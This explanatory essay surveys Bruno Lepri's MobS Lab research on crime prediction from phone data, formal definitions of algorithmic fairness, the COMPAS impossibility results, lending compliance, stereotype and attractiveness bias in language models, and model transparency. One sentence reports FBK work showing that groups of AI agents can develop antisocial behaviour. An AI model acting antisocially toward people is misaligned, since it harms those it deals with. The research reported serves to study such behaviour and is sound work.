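# Bruno Lepri and the Mobile and Social Computing Lab on fair and accountable algorithms

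## The lab and its case for scrutinising algorithms

The Mobile and Social Computing Lab (MobS Lab) is a research group at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento in northern Italy. Its members study human behaviour through the data people generate when they make a call, pay by card or carry a phone across a city. Bruno Lepri has led the lab since January 2014. He and a changing group of coauthors have also written about the decisions that companies and governments base on such data, and how to make those decisions fair and open to challenge. *Fair, transparent and accountable algorithmic decision-making processes* (Lepri, Oliver and colleagues, 2018), hereafter the 2018 paper, is the best-known statement of their view.

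The lab works in computational social science, the study of social behaviour with large data sets and computing methods. The field often uses call detail records, which phone operators keep for billing. Each record shows when someone made a call or sent a message and through which antenna. Because the operator knows each antenna's location, millions of these records can be combined into a rough map of where people are in a city at each hour. Such data can also be used in algorithmic decision-making, which means using a model's output to make or support a decision about people, such as whether to grant a loan or send a patrol to a street.

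In his 2024 CV, Lepri puts the lab at 15 to 20 researchers, postdocs and doctoral students, with backgrounds in computer science, physics, applied mathematics and social psychology. The lab was then part of FBK's Digital Society centre, but FBK's current profile page for Lepri lists it under the Augmented Intelligence Center. The lab's outside links come through Lepri's career. He was a postdoctoral fellow with Alex Pentland at the MIT Media Lab from 2010 to 2013, and Pentland became a regular coauthor. In 2015 he became an adviser to Data-Pop Alliance, a coalition on big data and development whose founders include the Media Lab and the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative. He took his doctorate at the University of Trento and co-directs two centres that FBK shares with the university, one for machine learning and one for computational social science. Recently the lab's members have also studied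 groups of AI agents, including how they cooperate and, in work FBK presented in February 2026, how they can develop antisocial behaviour.

Lepri has also worked in industry, in areas that the papers on fairness discuss. In 2017 he co-founded Profilio, which sells personality profiling for advertising and human resources. From August 2019 to May 2022 he was Chief AI Scientist at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, where his team worked on a model that estimates employability from a candidate's non-verbal behaviour in hiring interviews. Since July 2022 he has been Chief Scientific Officer of Ipazia, a startup with clients in banking, insurance, energy and human resources. Hiring is the 2018 paper's first example of a decision that people now hand to algorithms. Lepri, its lead author, has worked on such tools himself and has had a stake in their acceptance.

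### Crime and phone data

One example of this work is the lab's research on crime, which began with a competition in London in September 2013. Telefónica, the Open Data Institute and MIT gave teams a collection of data sets and asked for socially useful ideas. Lepri's team won first prize with a project on predicting crime from footfall. *Once Upon a Crime* (Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues, 2014) turned the project into a test of whether phone activity could show which small areas of London would have a lot of crime in the coming month.

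Telefónica had divided the city into 124,119 cells. It estimated how many people were in each cell during every hour of three weeks around Christmas 2012, based on the calls its antennas handled and its market share. It also estimated how many of them were at home, at work or visiting, and their split by gender and age. From these figures the team computed averages, spreads and entropies (measures of how varied the mix of people in a place is), and added 68 official statistics about the local population. This produced about 6,000 candidate variables, which a selection step cut to 68. The team then trained a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%.

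Always guessing the more common class would have been right 53.15% of the time. A model using only the official statistics was right 62.18% of the time, one using only the phone data 68.37%, and one using both 69.54%. The twenty most useful variables all came from the phone data, and eleven of them concerned the share of people at home.

So phone data did better than census-style statistics, which are expensive to collect and go out of date. But the threshold for a "hotspot" was lower than the word suggests. A cell counted as one if it had more than five crimes in January 2013, when the median was five and the worst cell had 289. (Bogomolov and colleagues call the more common class "high crime", but it was presumably "low crime", since at most half of the cells can be above the median.) The phone data also ran to 5 January, a few days into the month whose crimes the model was supposed to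 predict. The six official statistics kept after selection included the share of residents born abroad and the largest migrant population. These are likely proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity.

In *Socio-economic, built environment, and mobility conditions associated with crime* (2020), a study led from the lab, De Nadai, Xu and colleagues examined crime in Bogotá, Boston, Los Angeles and Chicago. They aimed less to forecast crime than to find out which features of a neighbourhood go with it. They left out variables such as the percentage of black residents but kept an index of ethnic diversity. They sorted the other features of each area into three groups: social conditions (poverty, unemployment, turnover of residents), the built environment (land use, block size, age of buildings, walkability) and mobility. To measure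 mobility in every city except Chicago, where they had no phone data, they fed call detail records into a simulation of daily trips, then counted the people who stopped in an area and the trips that brought in outsiders.

The model has the form log E(Y) = Xβ + b, where Y is the number of crimes in an area, X contains the features, β contains their weights, and b accounts for similarities between neighbouring areas that the features don't capture. The table gives the share of variation in crime that the features alone explain.

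| Features in the model | Bogotá | Boston | Los Angeles | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The area's own residents, shops, food and nightlife | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus social conditions and built environment | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus mobility | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | no phone data |

Most of the gain in the American cities came from social conditions and buildings. Phone data raised the explained share by five or six points in Boston and Bogotá. In Los Angeles they did not change it, although predictions for areas held out of the model improved slightly. The London result had suggested a larger role for phone data.

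The weights also differed from city to city. Mixed land use was associated with less crime in Bogotá and Los Angeles but more in Boston. High-crime areas were disadvantaged in Boston and Los Angeles, as criminological theory predicts, but better off in Bogotá. When the team built a model from only the features that had the same direction of association with crime in every city, it did worse than the full model. De Nadai cautiously concluded in *Crime in large cities*, FBK's press release on the study, that no model yet suits every city. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone considering buying a crime model trained elsewhere.

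De Nadai and colleagues suggest that under-reporting may partly explain the Bogotá result, and they concede that no independent data exist against which to check police records for bias. This matters for fairness because, if people in poor districts report fewer crimes, a model trained on police records partly reflects who calls the police. De Nadai and colleagues also remark that the easiest way to predict crime is to model the few places that already have the most of it. In the London study, phone data predicted crime better than official statistics or a naive guess, but the researchers did not test them against predictions based on the previous month's crimes.

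Later work from Trento closed part of the gap. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) used past crime records from four American cities to forecast crime twelve hours ahead in cells of 0.2 square kilometres. Adding mobility data improved the forecasts, and adding both mobility data and social statistics gave the best results in every city. Lepri is not an author, but Campedelli describes himself as a research scientist in the MobS Lab.

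Campedelli is also first author of "Computational approaches and the future of urban crime research", which *Nature* published in July 2026. According to FBK's *Safer cities with AI and algorithms* (2026), the University of Trento led the study, with a contribution from FBK; Campedelli holds posts at both, and Lepri is a coauthor. The team surveyed the research literature and found strong growth in the use of computational methods and new data, such as phone locations and satellite images. They argue that these should supplement traditional research on crime, not replace it, and that AI should help test claims about causes instead of serving as a black box for prediction. Campedelli agrees with critics that earlier predictive policing software was biased against minorities. He adds that much of today's data may misrepresent the communities under study because companies collect it for commercial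 purposes. The team also finds that Italy trails other Western countries in making crime data available, which makes it hard to judge whether any safety policy works. Lepri said that AI must go beyond guessing where the next crime will happen and "help understand the root causes of crime". The London paper, by contrast, offered police departments guidance on where to invest their efforts.

### *The Tyranny of Data?*

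The move towards caution had started much earlier. In the book chapter *The Tyranny of Data?*, Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016) argued for scrutinising algorithms that help allocate public goods such as safety, health, credit and jobs.

Human decisions about who gets what have a long record of bias and corruption, and Lepri and colleagues see the turn to data as a search for something more objective. The problem, they argue, is how institutions use the data. They borrow from the economist William Easterly, whose book *The Tyranny of Experts* argues that aid agencies and their advisers treat poverty as a technical problem and ignore the rights of the poor. In one of his cases, soldiers in the Mubende district of Uganda drove farmers from their homes so that a British company could plant trees, as part of a World Bank project to raise the region's income. Easterly describes a cycle in which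 the experts' reasons pass for objective, the people affected cannot see how the decision was made, and nobody answers for the harm. The chapter uses "tyranny of data" to mean the same top-down style of government, with a data-driven model in place of the expert.

This is an analogy, and Lepri and colleagues do not document a data project that harmed anyone the way the Mubende project harmed those farmers. Their evidence of harm comes from other people's research on credit, policing and background checks. But the argument doesn't really need the comparison, because one can check for any system whether an agency presents the model as neutral, whether the people affected can see how it works, and whether they can appeal.

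The chapter discusses crime prediction twice, first as a promising use of algorithms. Lepri and colleagues cite the lab's own hotspot studies and describe how police forces had taken up similar ideas. Los Angeles, Atlanta and more than 50 other American cities were using PredPol, a program that marks boxes of 500 by 500 feet where crime is most likely. The evidence of benefit is thin. Police in Santa Cruz, California, reported a dramatic fall in burglaries after adopting such software, but the chapter does not compare the city with towns that didn't use it.

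Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a trait such as race or gender. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that does not mention the trait still puts one group at a disadvantage. Predictive policing can produce the second form. If a model relies too heavily on postcodes, it marks low-income African-American neighbourhoods as criminal, and the police target the people who live there. Lepri and colleagues use "direct discrimination" more loosely than a lawyer would, since they say that merely sorting people into categories can be a form of it.

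They name other causes of the same harm. An agency may use a model in a setting it does not fit, a problem the four-city study would later warn against. Biased data may also be used both to train a model and to prove that it works. In policing, this would mean sending officers where past records point and counting the arrests they make there as proof that the model is right. A person can also be penalised for what others did. Some credit card companies cut customers' limits because other people who shopped in the same stores had poor repayment histories.

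The chapter partly accepts the objection that older methods were no better. Hundreds of thousands of people have lost jobs or housing because companies running conventional background checks made simple errors, such as mistaken identity. Lepri and colleagues expect automation to remove such errors, which seems optimistic because a program can also match the wrong records. They argue more convincingly that if the new system is opaque, unfair outcomes will persist for different reasons, which will be far harder to find.

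Lepri and colleagues respond to these risks with four demands, stated in the chapter's introduction and regrouped as three requirements near its end. Algorithms used for public purposes should be transparent and accountable. They should use personal information only with explicit consent, and individuals should own and control that information. Analysts who work with aggregated, anonymised data should still protect privacy. The people affected should help test the systems in "living labs", where volunteers try them in daily life. The crime studies fall under the third demand, since operators had gathered the records for billing and the researchers received them in anonymised form.

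### The 2018 paper and its sequel

The 2018 paper, which appeared online in 2017, is narrower and covers two risks, discrimination and lack of transparency. Lepri wrote it with Nuria Oliver, Emmanuel Letouzé, Alex Pentland and Patrick Vinck. For each risk, they explain how the problem arises and review technical remedies, almost all of them other researchers' work. The paper contains no new experiment. It ends with a project from the authors' own circle, Open Algorithms (OPAL), which runs approved queries on a company's servers so that the raw data never leave them.

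Lepri and colleagues define transparency as openness about both the data and the workings of a model, accountability as accepting responsibility for actions and decisions, and fairness as the absence of discrimination or bias. Fairness is the hardest of the three to define precisely, because researchers have translated it into several mathematical conditions that can conflict.

The introduction cites the international relations writer Parag Khanna instead of Easterly. Khanna argues that a data-driven technocracy would serve people better than today's representative democracy, and the introduction then turns to the critics. Two of the chapter's four demands also get less attention. Lepri and colleagues state that they will not discuss data ownership, privacy, informed consent or the public's limited understanding of algorithms. This keeps a short review manageable, but it is inconsistent with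 the choice of OPAL as the project, because OPAL is primarily a way of protecting data. Lepri and colleagues admit that OPAL does not fully address fairness or transparency, and that it does nothing about how companies internally use the data they hold.

Lepri, Oliver and Pentland (2021) returned to privacy in *Ethical Machines*, which built on the two earlier texts and divided the subject into three areas: privacy and data ownership, transparency and accountability, and fairness. In the first area, they are concerned that data may leak and that models can infer things a person never disclosed, such as sexual orientation or political views, from ordinary data such as Facebook "likes". One of their examples is psychological targeting, in which a company predicts people's personalities from their digital traces and uses the predictions to influence their behaviour. Profilio, which Lepri had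 co-founded four years earlier, applies personality recognition to advertising.

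## Definitions of fairness and the lab's tests for bias

Avoiding discrimination or bias is too vague a goal to build into software, so a lender needs a condition that a computer can check. Lepri and colleagues review the main definitions of fairness in the 2018 paper, and each one fails in some situation.

### The definitions and how they fail

The simplest fairness rule is to leave out sensitive attributes. For example, a lender would not give its model an applicant's race. But the model can often recover this information from proxies such as postcodes.

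Blindness can also do harm where nobody is prejudiced. Lepri and colleagues take an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her coauthors. In one culture the most talented students study engineering and science and the less talented study finance, while in a second culture the reverse is true. An employer from the second culture who wants economists, unaware of this difference, will look for finance graduates everywhere and so hire weak candidates from the first culture. The employer could have avoided this mistake by considering the candidates' culture.

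Statistical parity requires each group to receive a given outcome at the same rate. For a loan and two groups A and B, this means P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). An auditor can check this without knowing who would have repaid, which helps explain its popularity. Researchers have also built learning algorithms that penalise departures from it. But if 50 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 20 of 100 in another, a bank that approves 35 from each group has to refuse at least 15 good borrowers in the first and lend to at least 15 bad ones in the second. Parity also does not protect individuals, because the bank could satisfy it by choosing its 35 borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other.

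Dwork and her coauthors proposed individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the task should be treated similarly. The formal condition is D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y). M(x) is person x's probability of receiving each outcome, D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. For example, two nearly identical loan applicants must have nearly identical chances of getting a loan.

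The definition does not supply d, the measure of how similar two people are. Lepri and colleagues say only that it is "externally defined", but whoever defines it largely decides which decisions count as fair. If a bank counts two people as similar when their incomes match, then a woman whose employer underpays her is not similar to a better-paid man, and the bank may turn her down. Lepri and colleagues compare individual fairness to John Roemer's strict equality of opportunity, in which people can get ahead equally well through their own choices, whatever their circumstances. A measure consistent with Roemer's idea would have to discount those circumstances, and someone would first have to decide which differences between people count as circumstances and which as choices.

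A version by Joseph and coauthors applies to an algorithm that learns by choosing applicants and seeing how they turn out. It may not favour a weaker applicant over a stronger one at any step. The team proved that an algorithm can follow this rule and still arrive at the best decisions, only slightly more slowly. Lepri and colleagues present the rule as a formal version of John Rawls's "fair equality of opportunity", under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, wherever in society they start. The rule fits Rawls's principle only loosely, because he also cared about how people become qualified, which the algorithm takes as given.

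Moritz Hardt and coauthors proposed a condition that they also call equality of opportunity. Among people who would repay, each group should have the same chance of approval: P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B). A perfect predictor always meets this condition, but it fails statistical parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. Hardt's team showed how to adjust any trained model to meet the condition, using the model's predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group. They tested the method on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, with race as the sensitive attribute. They also argue that the condition gives lenders an incentive to predict better, because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender.

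The method's weakness is that it needs a reliable target variable, meaning a record of the outcome the model is supposed to predict. In lending, that outcome is whether an applicant would repay, and a bank never finds this out for the people it refused. Police records are no more reliable, given the under-reporting that De Nadai and colleagues suspected in Bogotá. Hardt's team concede that their framework can measure unfairness but cannot prove that a model is fair.

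### COMPAS and the impossibility results

COMPAS is an American program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and courts have used its scores in sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased against black defendants, although it was about equally accurate for black and white defendants. ProPublica complained, among other things, that white defendants who later reoffended had received lower risk scores. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same risk for a black defendant as for a white one.

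These statements can both be true. The company was appealing to calibration, which requires that in every group, a fraction z of the people given a risk of z turn out positive. ProPublica compared how the program treated people whose later behaviour was the same. Jon Kleinberg and coauthors turned this second idea into two conditions. The average score of people who turn out positive should be the same in every group ("balance for the positive class"), and so should the average score of people who turn out negative. They proved that no scoring method can satisfy calibration and both balance conditions, except in very special cases. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Sam Corbett-Davies and coauthors, proved similar results for yes-or-no predictions.

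An invented example shows why. Take two groups of 100 defendants and a program that flags some of them as likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the program flags | 40 | 16 |
| Others it wrongly flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders it finds | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 20% | 5% |

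Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be flagged.

No amount of tuning removes the gap. Let p be the share of a group that will reoffend (the base rate), t the share of reoffenders the program finds, and v the share of its flags that are right. In a group of N people there are tpN correct flags, so there must be tpN(1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives

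false positive rate = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If t and v are the same in both groups, only the last factor can differ. It is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, which gives false positive rates of 20% and 5%. For these rates to be equal, the groups must have the same base rate, or the program must never flag anyone wrongly or must flag nobody at all, which would make it useless. A court could equalize the rates by having the program wrongly flag 16 people in group B instead of 4, but then only half of the flags in that group would be right, against 80% in group A.

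Kleinberg's result for scores follows from similar arithmetic. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate. If reoffenders average 0.8 in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. For group A, half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2 makes the base rate of 0.5. When base rates differ, the averages for non-reoffenders can also match only if prediction is perfect.

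ProPublica and the company judged COMPAS by different standards, and it could not meet both because the two races had different recorded rates of reoffending. This does not show that the program was fair. The theorem takes the recorded rates as accurate, but part of the difference between them may come from closer policing of black neighbourhoods.

### Who chooses the definition?

Lepri and colleagues conclude that people who demand fairness from an algorithm must also study each problem and decide which notion of fairness matters most for it, and that the answer depends on a person's political philosophy. Besides Rawls, they mention Robert Nozick, a libertarian who in their account worried that removing existing biases would harm new groups, and Ronald Dworkin, an egalitarian who argued for equality of resources.

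This seems right, but it gives a lender or a court no procedure for choosing a definition of fairness. None of the three philosophers gives a formula. A follower of Dworkin might want statistical parity to make up for unequal starting points, or might think that a loan decision is the wrong place to correct them. Lepri and colleagues call for lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists to test different measures in the real world. They also call for a modelling framework to help officials make "maximally fair" decisions, but this would require choosing a definition of fairness first.

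American lenders have had to choose a definition of fairness anyway, because the law has forbidden discrimination in credit for about 50 years and they have used algorithms for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders comply.

Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. Reviewers first check a model's variables for sensitive attributes and obvious proxies; some firms keep green, yellow and red lists. For the riskiest models, they then compare results across groups, but firms use different measures. Some use the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's and so measures the distance from statistical parity. One lender instead uses a test closer to calibration. It compares the default rates its model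 predicts for each group with that group's past default rates, and is concerned only if the model would widen the gap. When past default rates differ between groups, a model can easily pass this test and fail the adverse impact ratio test.

Regulators have not told lenders which test to use or how large a disparity is acceptable, but they expect firms to look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most interviewees described dropping one variable at a time and retraining. A few firms generate thousands of candidate models and take the fairest of those within 1 or 2% of the best performance, while others accept no loss of performance. Business executives make the final decision and can overrule the fair-lending team if they accept the legal risk.

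Many lenders also believe they can't legally use the methods computer scientists recommend. Hardt's adjustment, for example, requires knowing each person's group, and lenders fear that using race while building a model would itself be direct discrimination. Black and colleagues think this fear is exaggerated, but it influences how firms build models. Much of the industry still relies on blindness, the first approach that the 2018 paper rejects. For most loans, the testers don't know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. Many firms keep even these estimates, and sometimes the test results, from the people who build the models. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it.

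The study largely supports the objection to the 2018 paper. Without a procedure, firms use whatever an examiner will accept and an executive will pay for. But discretion also let some firms try better methods. One engineer said that debiasing with generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other, worked far better than dropping variables.

The interviews also suggest that inspection matters more than the choice of formula. Lenders test their models mainly because examiners visit regularly, and several interviewees said that nobody would do the work otherwise. The 2018 paper calls for better measures but barely covers inspection. Inspection, however, depends on politics. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main regulator in the study, has removed liability for disparate impact (the American term for indirect discrimination)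 from its credit rules. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and people may exaggerate their own compliance, so the average lender could well be doing less than the interviewees describe.

### Measuring bias in newer models

Lepri's later work on fairness includes a small contribution to debiasing, *Reprogramming FairGANs with Variational Auto-Encoders* (Nobile, Santin and colleagues, 2022), which he coauthored. The paper adapted to new tasks *FairGAN* (2018), a generator of synthetic data designed to satisfy statistical parity. Eitan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* that a classifier trained on fair synthetic data can still be unfair when applied to real data.

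More recently the lab has measured bias in language models. In *The LLM Wears Prada* (2025), Luca, Beneduce and colleagues tested whether the models can tell a person's gender from their shopping, and whether they rely on stereotypes to do it. Three of the four authors, including Lepri, belong to the MobS Lab.

The researchers used Amazon purchase data from 2018 to 2022 that American volunteers had donated. They kept 1,781 women and 1,668 men who did not share their accounts and had bought an average of 272 items each. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ 32B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave each model a person's purchases and asked it to predict the buyer's gender and briefly explain the decision. In a second round, they dropped the request for an explanation and told the models to give an unbiased answer that did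 not rely on stereotypes.

In the first round, the models' F1 scores, which combine how many of their guesses were right with how many people of each gender they found, ranged from 0.666 to 0.698. Random guessing would score about 0.5. A purchase history is therefore a moderately good proxy for gender, so a shop can't make its recommendations gender-blind just by deleting the gender field from its records.

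The second instruction hardly changed accuracy; F1 fell by 0.008 on average. But the models hedged more in their explanations, and in 2.2% (QwQ) to 7.1% (GPT-4o) of cases they gave no usable answer. The products that Gemma linked most strongly to each gender also looked less stereotypical, as cookware disappeared from the women's list and socks moved to the top of the men's. The explanations still contained stereotypes, however, such as the idea that electronic cables suggest a man. When FBK publicised the study in September 2026, it likewise concluded that asking a model to avoid stereotypes is not enough.

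To test whether the models exaggerated real differences between men's and women's shopping, Luca and colleagues also compared the models' associations with actual purchases. Gemma misidentified one man as a woman partly because he had bought tooth whitener and skin cleanser, although 17.2% of the men in the data had bought such products. Gemma also treated books as neutral for one customer and as a sign that another was a woman. The product categories the models associated with men overlapped by 57 to 62% with those associated with men in the purchase data, compared with 46 to 50% for women.

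Some of the individual mismatches are weaker evidence of bias than the overlap figures. In the data, vehicle lift kits and DVD players were among the most "female" products, but the models linked them to men, which Luca and colleagues count as bias. However, a category needed only 33 entries to qualify, and when researchers test many categories at the 5% level, some will look gendered by chance.

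The other study, *Uncovering an Attractiveness Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025), tested whether LLaVA 1.5, an open model that processes both images and text, shows the human tendency to credit good-looking strangers with unrelated virtues. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The study was not a MobS Lab project, and Lepri is the only author from FBK. The first author is Aditya Gulati of ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain. The last is Nuria Oliver, who coauthored the 2018 paper and now also works at the institute.

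The team took photographs of 462 people and made a second version of each with the beauty filter of a popular selfie app. Human raters had judged 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. For each of the 924 images, the researchers prompted LLaVA to choose between two words in 91 scenarios, such as "confident" or "insecure" and "doctor" or "nurse". They varied the order of the options and repeated every run three times, for a total of about a million prompts.

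This design avoids the main difficulty with individual fairness, which is the need for a measure of similarity between people, because each comparison uses two pictures of the same person. Any consistent difference in the answers has to come from the filter.

LLaVA's answers differed significantly in 77 of the 91 scenarios. It labelled 84% of the filtered faces confident, but only 39% of the originals. It chose "pilot" over "flight attendant" 75% of the time for men and 25% for women. The published version, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues' *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), extended the test to seven open models and used a stricter threshold for significance. On average, the filter changed the answers in 83.8% of scenarios, ranging from 79.1% for Phi-3.5 to 90.1% for DeepSeek. In the 33 scenarios that paired a good trait with a bad one, it changed the answers in 92.6%, almost always in favour of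 the filtered face. (The abstract gives 86.2% and 94.8%, which do not match the results.) Gender bias was also stronger for the filtered faces in five of the seven models.

These percentages count how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. With 462 pairs of faces and twelve answers per image, even a small shift can be significant. The models also had no neutral option, whereas an employer's system could decline to judge character from a photograph. Besides beautifying a face, a filter may make it look younger. *StylisticBias*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, separates such cues. It uses 500 generated, realistic faces, each with about 50 versions that change one visual attribute at a time. The paper reports tests of six models and concludes that a few cues drive most of the bias.

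Most of the models in both studies are now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there are newer versions of Llama 3.3, QwQ, Qwen2, Phi-3.5 and LLaVA 1.5. The attractiveness study never covered the leading commercial models, because the owners of the photographs forbid sending them to models run on a company's servers. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the general problem remains. In August 2026 LeMagIT reported, in *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »*, that the AI security firm Giskard had tested 23 models, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in ten languages and found harmful stereotypes in all of them.

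## Explaining decisions and assigning responsibility for them

Researchers can measure bias across thousands of decisions without being able to tell a rejected borrower why she was turned down or who must answer for the decision. Explaining the rejection requires transparency, which Lepri and colleagues describe at one point in their 2018 paper as the ability to understand a model. Accountability means it is clear who is responsible for the decision.

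Models can be transparent to different degrees. The strictest standard requires that a person be able to grasp the whole model at once, which is possible with a short scorecard but not with a large neural network. A looser standard requires an intuitive explanation of each input, parameter and calculation. The loosest requires only an understanding of the algorithm that trained the model.

The paper's definition of accountability is rather weak, because knowing who is responsible gives the borrower no power over them. Under the stronger definition in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017), a bank is accountable to a customer if it has to justify its decision to her and may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds a discussion between the two sides and insists that accountability requires a sanction. By this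 standard, a bank that publishes its model but ignores every complaint is transparent but unaccountable. A regulator that can question and punish a bank can make it accountable while its model stays secret, which is roughly how American fair-lending examinations work.

Binns also considers what makes a justification adequate. Some online lenders look at how fast applicants scroll through a website, or whether they use capital letters correctly, because these habits correlate with creditworthiness. The lender may think the correlation justifies refusing a loan, while the customer thinks it has nothing to do with her. Binns argues that the lender must appeal to principles all reasonable people could accept, such as equality of opportunity. But people who accept that principle still define it differently, so the disagreement over definitions of fairness returns.

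### Three kinds of opacity

A decision process is opaque when the people it affects cannot see into it or understand it. Lepri and colleagues adopt a classification of opacity by Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology.

Intentional opacity protects a company's intellectual property. Legislation could reduce it by pushing decision-makers towards open-source systems, though Lepri and colleagues expect powerful commercial and government interests to obstruct this. They cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example of such legislation, which is an odd choice because it does not require anyone to publish source code.

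Illiterate opacity arises because most people lack the technical skills to understand a model. The proposed remedies are education in computational thinking and independent experts who advise the people affected. Education is slow, and an expert can do little if the company won't let anyone see the model.

Intrinsic opacity comes from methods, such as deep learning, whose results even specialists find hard to interpret. The remedy is to use a model that people can interpret, though it may be less accurate.

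### Why publishing the code is not enough

Lepri and colleagues argue that disclosing an algorithm's source code, inputs and outputs is sometimes impossible and often not enough to remedy its opacity. A bank can't know in advance whether an applicant will default, so it relies on indirect signs such as credit history, income or even patterns of phone use. Applicants who knew which signs counted could change them without becoming more likely to repay. The bank may also have a legitimate interest in hiding its model from competitors, and the data may be too sensitive to share. Regulations can also limit disclosure in finance and healthcare.

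Even full disclosure may not explain a decision. If a program makes random choices, someone who reruns it on the same data may get a different result. If a model updates itself after every decision, a critic may study a different version from the one that refused the applicant. A bank could solve both problems by recording its random numbers and archiving each version, so these are arguments for better records. Whether gaming is a concern also depends on the variable, since an applicant who "games" a credit score by paying every bill on time has become a better borrower.

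### Checking a model from outside

An auditor can treat a model as a black box, feeding it inputs and studying the outputs. Kun explains that the method grew out of discrimination studies in which two testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. Gulati's pairs of filtered and unfiltered faces follow the same logic.

Lepri and colleagues describe an audit of Google's Ad Settings page by Datta and coauthors, who checked whether visiting websites on a given topic changed the ads a user saw. In some cases the ads changed significantly even though the settings page showed no profiling. The audit showed that the page was incomplete, but the team could only guess why. Lepri and colleagues therefore report that black-box testing is the least powerful of the available methods.

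LIME, a technique by Ribeiro and coauthors, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model might show that, for applicants like this one, debt counts for twice as much as income. LIME works on any classifier, and Ribeiro's team tested with human subjects whether it helps them spot a classifier they should not trust. But the simple model approximates the bank's model only for applicants similar to that one. Lepri and colleagues acknowledge that explanations produced after the fact do not necessarily reveal how a model works.

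### Proving that a lender followed its rule

Joshua Kroll and coauthors devised a way for a decision-maker to prove something about a secret rule without revealing it. Suppose a bank has a rule f that turns an applicant's data x into "approve" or "refuse". In January it publishes

c = Commit(f, r),

where r is a long random number. This is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out f from c, and the bank cannot later produce a different rule that matches the same c.

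In March Anna applies, with an income of €30,000 and debts of €12,000, and the bank refuses her. With the refusal it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the bank knows an f and an r for which c = Commit(f, r) and f(x) = "refuse". Anna, or an expert acting for her, can check the proof with public software. She then knows that the bank fixed its rule before she applied and that the rule refuses someone with her data. If other applicants check their proofs against the same c, they know that the bank used the same rule for them.

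This protects applicants from favouritism and from rules invented afterwards. But the bank could pass the test with a rule that refuses everyone from certain postcodes. It could show that f does not take race as an input by using software verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a given property. That would establish only blindness. To prove that its decisions satisfy statistical parity, the bank would need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and someone would still have to decide that parity was the right condition. Anna also doesn't learn why the rule led to a refusal or what she could do about it.

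### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

In a widely read 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin challenged the idea that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as credit histories or criminal records, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses only age, sex and previous offences and is about as accurate as COMPAS.

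Rudin also objected to explaining black boxes after the fact. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person receiving it can't tell whether it is wrong in hers.

Lepri and colleagues say only that interpretable models "might" be less accurate, and for images or speech they may well be. But lending and sentencing, two of their main examples, mostly use the kind of data Rudin had in mind. A lender that insists on a black box should therefore have to show how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. An interpretable model can still be unfair. One rule in Rudin's example singles out young men, though everyone can see the rule and object to it.

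### The right to an explanation in EU law

The 2018 paper refers to the GDPR's "right to an explanation" as established, although scholars were already disputing whether it existed, as Binns pointed out at the time. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman held that the regulation would create such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that a right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in the non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they thought a general description of the system could satisfy.

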